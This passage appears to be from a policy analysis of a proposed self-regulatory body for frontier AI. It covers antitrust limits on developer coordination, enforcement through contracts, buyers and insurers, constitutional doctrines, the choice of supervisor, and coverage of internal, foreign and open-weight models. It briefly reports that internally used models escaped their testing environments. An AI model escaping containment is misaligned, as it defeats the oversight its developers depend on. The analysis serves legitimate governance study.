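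The founders have a commercial reason to want wide coverage. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to a Mozilla estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A one-month review that applied only to closed models would use up a quarter of that lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", but that they "don't have huge moats" against cheaper rivals.

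Their opponents have commercial motives too. On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, and that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away. Almost everyone involved would profit from winning the dispute, so motives are a poor guide to whether a particular rule is justified.

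Thomas replies that the costs of taking part "pale beside frontier-scale compute". He is right about large developers. In the earlier example of a $200 million budget, a company that spent $5 billion a year on compute paid about $7 million, or 0.14% of that spending. But a start-up with a research budget of $300 million could spend almost 7% of it on preparing for assessments if it had to hire 20 engineers at $1 million each. A lighter process for developers with few users would reduce this burden.

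But his reply doesn't cover rules that a rival can't meet however much it spends. Suppose a standard required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, because other people already have copies. The rule might still be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For a less dangerous model, it would mainly protect the companies that sell access to closed models.

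The body could separate these cases by requiring a result instead of a business model. For example, it could test whether outsiders with a set budget can retrain an open-weight model to restore a dangerous ability that its developer removed, and pass the model if they can't. The body should also explain why any rule that excludes open models is necessary, and let their developers propose a less restrictive alternative. Giving these developers a voting seat would help, although one vote couldn't block a bad rule.

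So far the evidence that SAFA would shut out competitors is weak. Its first assessments would apparently cover the founders' own models, so its rules would slow the founders down before anyone else. The greater danger comes later, if governments or large customers begin to require a SAFA certificate while only the founders can vote in SAFA.

### What developers can agree without an exemption

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

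Enforcers from both parties doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

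The 2014 cyber-threat policy Woodward alluded to generally lets companies exchange technical details of attacks and defences, as long as they don't exchange prices, customer information or business plans. Mondaq suggests the same approach could cover many AI incidents, but not agreements about how fast to develop models. The table applies these distinctions and the court cases above to SAFA's possible work.

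| Activity | Likely position without an exemption |
|---|---|
| Sharing details of a jailbreak, attack or defence | Usually lawful |
| Reporting incidents in a common format | Usually lawful if reports leave out commercial plans |
| Writing a shared test, with each developer deciding how to respond to its results | Usually lawful if the process is fair and the test has a technical basis |
| Agreeing not to release models that fail the test | Uncertain, because a court would weigh the safety benefit against the lost competition |
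| Agreeing on release dates, a common pause or a limit on capability | High risk |
| Agreeing to deny chips or cloud services to developers outside the body | High risk |

A recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would probably be in the high-risk group. According to Asianet Newsable, he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. One developer can adopt such a limit alone, but a joint promise would restrict the quality of competing products.

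Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices could lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for slowing down together depends on a similar claim, that competition over speed is harmful. A narrow rule that stops the release of a model with a proven fault would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't restrain competition among safe models.

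Companies can get some legal certainty in advance. The Justice Department can state whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing options give developers more room than the dispute over a waiver implies. But neither agency's statements bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

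A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces that risk for some joint work, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that its protection is only partial. A qualifying standards organisation that notifies the government is liable only for actual losses, and a court must weigh the benefits of its standards before ruling them illegal. To qualify, the organisation must be open, balance different interests and offer appeals, which a body controlled by three founders might not do. This protection also doesn't extend to participating companies, so SAFA could qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed to triple damages.

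Thomas proposes that Congress include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law that creates the SRO. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The act requires the attorney general to consult the FTC's chairman and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. That finding would be harder to justify for safety work that the government's own enforcers already consider lawful than for a joint slowdown, the kind of agreement Ferguson distrusts most.

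## What makes the classifications binding

Developers can agree on many safety tests without an antitrust exemption, but someone still has to make them act on the results. If SAFA placed a model in its most dangerous class, the developer could release it anyway. A private body can pressure developers through their reputation, contracts, the demands of customers and insurers, and law. Only law can stop a company that is willing to lose goodwill, deposits and customers.

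### Reputation and contracts

A body can easily publish a bad result, and that result can hurt a developer that sells to banks or hospitals, or that wants to hire people who care about safety. But an F in the AI Safety Index didn't bar xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral from selling anything, and Anthropic gave up its guarantee for new releases even though caution was part of its public image. Reputation has the least effect when a developer thinks it is falling behind its competitors.

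A membership contract is stronger because a court can enforce it. Members could promise to submit every frontier model for testing and forfeit a deposit if they released one untested. If releasing a model a month early is worth $300 million, a $100 million deposit won't deter a developer. But members couldn't just raise the deposit to $1 billion, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the harm from the breach. The contract should also require long notice before a member leaves, so that no member can resign as soon as it gets a bad result.

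A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined how far this limits self-regulation by judging how much different authorities could achieve with each of 20 ways of controlling AI models in use, such as identity checks on customers, output filters and shut-off switches. Industry self-regulation was the weakest, because only one of the 20 would be a main lever for it, compared with seven for a national regulator and ten for cloud platforms. That one was making a model's reasoning visible to outsiders, since companies can agree on a common approach more easily than a legislature can write one.

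Ansari assigned these ratings himself, and a second rater checked only some of his underlying judgements about which methods are ready to use. He also defined self-regulation to exclude bodies that accredit independent auditors, and SAFA reportedly plans to accredit them. SAFA might therefore verify its members' claims better than his ratings imply. But accrediting auditors wouldn't extend its reach to a developer that declines to join, a company that runs a model on its own machines, or someone who retrains an open-weight model.

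### What buyers and insurers can demand

Customers can pressure a developer that never joined by refusing to buy a model without a certificate. Cloud platforms are especially well placed to do this because every request to a model they host passes through their systems. Google's cloud service, for example, runs its own filter for child abuse images on pictures customers send to Anthropic's Claude, as Ansari describes. A platform could likewise require a risk class for each model it hosts. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have stakes in frontier developers, so an agreement among them to accept only SAFA certificates could look like a boycott of rivals. Each platform should decide separately and accept any equivalent assessment.

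Thomas suggests that the federal government, another large customer, could buy only from developers that meet SRO standards approved by CAISI, the government's testing centre. This could start before Congress passed a law, and a public agency would have approved each standard before it affected anyone. The pressure on a developer would depend on how much it sells to the government. Suppose federal contracts bring in 2% of a developer's annual revenue, and meeting the standards would delay a product that earns half its revenue by two months. The delay would cost about 8% of annual revenue, so the developer might prefer to give up the contracts. A foreign developer with no federal contracts would lose no sales under this policy.

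Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for a model in a dangerous class, but they avoid the largest risks. Thomas points out that the $500 million private policy on a nuclear plant is smaller than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single airliner. A developer also has little reason to insure against a disaster that would bankrupt it, since it can't lose more than it owns.

Thomas also draws a comparison with cyber insurance, where insurers struggled for decades because companies kept their security data private and the data soon went out of date. Insurers have reduced losses in recent years mainly by insisting on familiar precautions, such as installing software updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could require basic security measures in the same way, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a model's capabilities in biology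 had crossed a threshold.

### One rule from proposal to court

FINRA's rules have legal force because Congress requires brokers to join a self-regulatory organization and the SEC supervises the rules. An AI body with the same powers might want to require any model scoring above a set threshold on a biological test to go through a trial with human volunteers before release.

Under Thomas's design, the body's technical staff would draft the rule, its board would vote on it, and the supervisor would then publish it for comment. A start-up might object that the trial would take three months and propose a cheaper test, and biologists might say the threshold was too high. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve an ordinary FINRA rule, reject it or open a longer review, and extensions can bring the total to 240 days. Once the supervisor approved the AI rule, every member would have to follow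 it.

A separate team of examiners would check whether developers complied by auditing the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Suppose they find that a developer released, without a trial, a model that scored above the mark. The developer replies that it tested an earlier version and has made only trivial changes since.

Thomas would first send this dispute to a process meant to fix the problem. The developer might agree to run the trial now and block detailed biology questions until it ends. Without an agreement, the body would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal the decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

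Thomas has changed his mind about who should impose the sanctions. In April, he would have let the SRO suspend a model, fine its developer and, in extreme cases, end its ability to operate. By July, he expected the SRO to handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, and the supervisor to concentrate on suspensions and large fines. The July version would be easier to defend in court, but it makes serious enforcement depend on an agency that may be short of staff or under political pressure.

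Appeals could also take longer than the useful life of a model. If each of three appeals took six months, a dangerous model might stay in use for 18 months, or a safe one might stay off the market for just as long. The Cato Institute wants Congress to set deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer can keep a model in use, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal. Models in the top class could be kept offline during an appeal, while others could remain available with the disputed function switched off.

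### Ordering a rule or rewriting it

An SRO that has satisfied its minimum legal duties has little reason to write more rules. FERC, the electricity regulator, can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject and can reject the result, but it can't write the standard itself. The SEC can add to an SRO's rules, delete parts of them or cancel them.

The Federal Power Act lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas goes too far in saying that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. But enforcing an order doesn't produce a good standard. FERC's 2025 order on supply-chain security gave NERC 18 months to respond. If the response were inadequate and FERC allowed another 18 months, three years would pass before FERC had an acceptable draft. A supervisor with the SEC's power could start writing its own standard after the first 18 months.

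Thomas would combine the two powers, so that the AI supervisor could request a rule by a legal deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. The SEC rarely rewrites SRO rules, and Thomas expects the threat to be enough, because developers would rather draft a rule than have one imposed on them.

The power to rewrite rules could also let a politically motivated supervisor weaken a test or aim one at a developer it disliked. Thomas would limit the supervisor's changes to the SRO's assigned subjects and require it to give reasons a court can review. The public could comment on the supervisor's requests for new rules. These limits are worth the extra time because the restriction of Anthropic's Fable model in June gave developers good reason to fear arbitrary decisions.

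### Private rules need public approval

Compulsory rules raise a constitutional problem that voluntary ones mostly avoid. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, calls compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge". Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, almost 50 years after it first gave exchanges a formal role in regulating their members. An AI body could also start with voluntary participation, but it would need a different legal design before Congress made participation compulsory.

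Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government can't give its power to a private body without supervising how the body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that set miners' pay and hours according to agreements between the largest coal producers and the workers. The Court objected that private companies were regulating their competitors. In 1940 it upheld an amended law, under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

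If Congress made SAFA's rules binding on Meta, it would repeat the mistake of the first coal law. An SRO whose supervisor approves each rule would be much closer to the second law. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that a private company can recommend figures for a telephone subsidy fund as long as they don't take effect without a federal agency's approval. The Court said that approval was enough "regardless of how freely given."

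That ruling creates a problem for FINRA's fast procedure for minor rule changes, which take effect before the SEC has reviewed them. In April, Thomas wanted to copy this procedure, but by July he was arguing that the doctrine forbids any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval. FINRA still uses the procedure, but an AI body shouldn't count on courts to allow it. The supervisor could instead approve in advance a method for replacing test questions, so that each new set would apply an existing rule. The law should also require the supervisor to decide explicitly on every new rule, rather than copy the provision that counts a FINRA rule as approved if the SEC misses its deadline.

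### Horse racing and the expulsion of Alpine

Courts disagree more about whether a private body can enforce rules than whether it can write them. In 2020 Congress set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that proposes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the FTC had too little control over the authority's policies. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FTC change the rules.

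This solved the rulemaking problem but not the enforcement problem. *Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the court again ruled the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. The authority can investigate, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can overturn a penalty later, but the penalty usually takes effect at once, and an accused person may settle before the FTC sees the case.

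The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the law in a separate case. The states that brought the case had to show that the law would be invalid however officials applied it. They couldn't, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission before taking action.

Parties in both cases have petitioned the Supreme Court. The federal government defends the law, and its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and helps the FTC enforce them. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were pending on 8 September, and no ruling on them was known by early December.

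FINRA has faced a similar objection. It accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through an expedited hearing. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The decision was preliminary, but the court treated expulsion as more than a private organization disciplining a member, because an expelled brokerage can hardly stay in business. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

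An AI law should survive the stricter of the two horse-racing decisions. The SRO would ask the supervisor before opening a formal investigation, and no serious penalty would take effect until the supervisor approved it. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules itself alongside the SRO, which helps, but he would still let the SRO impose lighter sanctions alone, and the Fifth Circuit might object to those too.

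### Does supervision destroy the advantage of self-regulation?

Cato's main objection is that fixing the constitutional problem would remove the reason for having a self-regulatory organization (SRO). A loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

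The history of securities regulation supports Cato's concern. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after the exchanges' self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to approve their rules, review their discipline and write its own requirements. Cato expects an AI body with broad powers to come under greater government control in the same way.

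This is a good argument against giving one private body every function, but it exaggerates the likely delay. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. If they released 20 frontier models a year and contested a quarter of the results, the supervisor would decide five cases a year. It could review each one before a penalty took effect, which would be much harder for the SEC with more than 3,000 brokerages. Technical staff could still update tests quickly under an approved method. Cato accepts a similar division, in which private experts do the research and testing and the government keeps the power to exclude a developer or suspend a model.

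Thomas replies to critics that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same pay, funding and speed as a self-regulatory organization (SRO), but never has. This argument relies on Congress's past behavior, so it would be much weaker if Congress created a well-paid AI agency.

### Who appoints the board, and who can fire it

A more radical objection comes from the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause normally requires the president to nominate and the Senate to confirm anyone who exercises significant federal authority, though Congress can let the president, courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers aren't appointed in either way, so Morgan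 concludes that an AI version would be unlawful too.

The foundation made this argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, and it isn't established law. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the horse-racing authority because the authority was private. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that this reasoning would let the government escape constitutional limits by hiring a private company. The argument has some force, since a racetrack fine has the same effect whether a public or a private body imposes it. If the Supreme Court agreed with Cato, FINRA and any AI SRO would need a new way of choosing their leaders.

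Thomas published his design a week before Morgan's article and doesn't discuss the Appointments Clause. His replies to the nondelegation problem could make the appointments problem worse. When courts decide whether a corporation is really part of the government, they consider whether Congress created it for public purposes and whether the government has permanent power to appoint most of its board. A supervisor that controlled the SRO too closely might turn it into a government body whose directors had to be appointed as the Constitution requires.

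Thomas keeps the body private by letting the supervisor veto board candidates but not choose them. His suggestion that the statute could name the first independent governors is riskier, because Congress can't appoint federal officers. Having the head of the supervising department appoint them would be safer, but it would give the president more influence over the board.

The president's power to dismiss officials also affects the design. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect some agency leaders from dismissal. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress can't give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)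 notes that the majority cited the Federal Reserve as an office without executive power. A supervisor that blocks AI models would have trouble claiming that it also lacks executive power.

Thomas concludes that an AI regulator's independence now has to come from the SRO's board, which alone could remove its members. The argument works only if courts continue to treat the SRO as private. If they decided that the board members were federal officers, the members might lose their protection against dismissal as well. Even a secure board would have limited independence, because a president could tell the supervisor to reject its rules or cut its budget. Court review would help against an unreasoned rejection, but it would be slow.

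### Choosing the supervisor

The president can now dismiss the leaders of the likely candidates for supervisor, so Thomas would choose among them based on their expertise and fit with the job. The table draws on his comparison.

| Supervisor | Expertise | Security clearances | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Most experience with SROs, but little knowledge of AI | Lacks the systems for secret cyber and biological tests | The president can dismiss its commissioners |
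| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests frontier models, but has never supervised an SRO | Would probably need more cleared staff | Part of a department that answers to the president and promotes industry |
| New agency | Could recruit for the job, but would start with nothing | Would have to set up secure sites and clear its staff | The president could dismiss its leaders |

The Bessent plan would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor. The SEC's experience would be useful for hearings and rule approvals, but it would have to rely on other agencies to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Thomas now prefers to build the supervisor around CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. He would separate it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, which doesn't regulate anyone. In April he wanted a new agency that would only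 borrow CAISI's expertise, but he now thinks that option would be the hardest to get through Congress.

CAISI is the most practical choice, though its recent leadership changes are a warning. A statute should give the supervisor its own budget and enough permanent staff to keep working when a director leaves. It should also move the supervisor away from the parts of the Commerce Department that promote American technology companies, since an official who wants to increase AI exports may not want to suspend a leading model.

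### When a developer fails, refuses or keeps a model to itself

If a model fails a test, a voluntary body can withhold certification, publish the result and enforce any penalty in the membership contract. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) could require new safeguards and another test before release. If the model were already in use, the SRO could ask its supervisor to suspend it.

A voluntary body has a harder time dealing with a developer that refuses a test, because it has no bad result to publish and may not even know that the model exists. A legal requirement to pass before release would solve much of this. The body wouldn't have to prove that an untested model was dangerous, because no model could be released without a certificate. If the developer also refused to hand over its records, the supervisor, not the body, should demand them, since the power to compel evidence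 belongs to government.

Neither threat works against a developer that never intends to sell the model. A company might use its best system only to write software or carry out research. Hassabis's mandatory tests would be a condition for selling in the American market, so a purely internal model could avoid them. Keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, though. Cato mentions recent incidents in which models used internally escaped their testing environments.

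Thomas would close this gap by requiring models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too. The rule would need a clear starting point, because a developer can't test a model without running it. It could apply once anyone outside the testing team uses the model, or once the model can act on systems outside a sealed test area. Examiners could look for violations by comparing the developer's list of models with its computing records. The penalty would have to be a fine or an order to stop, since there would be no sales to block. The SRO could also refuse to assess a developer's next commercial model until the developer had tested the internal one.

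### Reaching foreign and open-weight models

Thomas would bring foreign models under the rules without making their developers members. The law would forbid American cloud companies, resellers and other businesses from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version they used. These businesses couldn't ignore an order from an American body, as a Chinese developer might.

The same approach would cover an open-weight model when an American business runs it for customers. The business could offer only models on the supervisor's register, and it would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't retrained its copy to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. Ansari explains that the declaration alone isn't enough because retraining can remove safeguards built into the model, while a cloud platform's separate filters and account limits can keep working as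 long as the platform controls them. The rules for hosted models should therefore also require protections outside the model.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home uses no cloud platform and needs no certificate. Thomas accepts that determined individuals will get around the rules, but says that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. He may be right about careless mistakes and faulty products, but a criminal planning an attack has every reason to use a private copy, so business rules would prevent less deliberate misuse than their share of traffic suggests. For the most dangerous open-weight models, the only effective control is to test them before anyone publishes the parameters. A US law can require this of American developers but not foreign ones.

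In the long run, Google's June proposal would have each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Developers would avoid repeated tests, and foreign models could be tested before release. But governments would have to trust one another's assessors, which is much easier for the United States and Britain than for the United States and China.

### The bills in Congress

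Most of these powers need a federal law. Several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill therefore give private bodies no power today. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would seek to block a dangerous model, and a private assessor's finding could serve as evidence but couldn't stop a release by itself.

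Hoefer proposes that any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress votes to keep it. This would make it easier to replace a body that had become a cartel of the largest developers. But a developer that expected the law to lapse would be tempted to delay disputes during the final year, so the law should let pending cases continue after it expires.

A state could give SAFA limited legal force before Congress acts. Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If Illinois accepted only SAFA-certified auditors, complying with state law would require a private certificate. The state would still need to supervise the certification, because constitutional due process also limits a state's power to let companies regulate their competitors.
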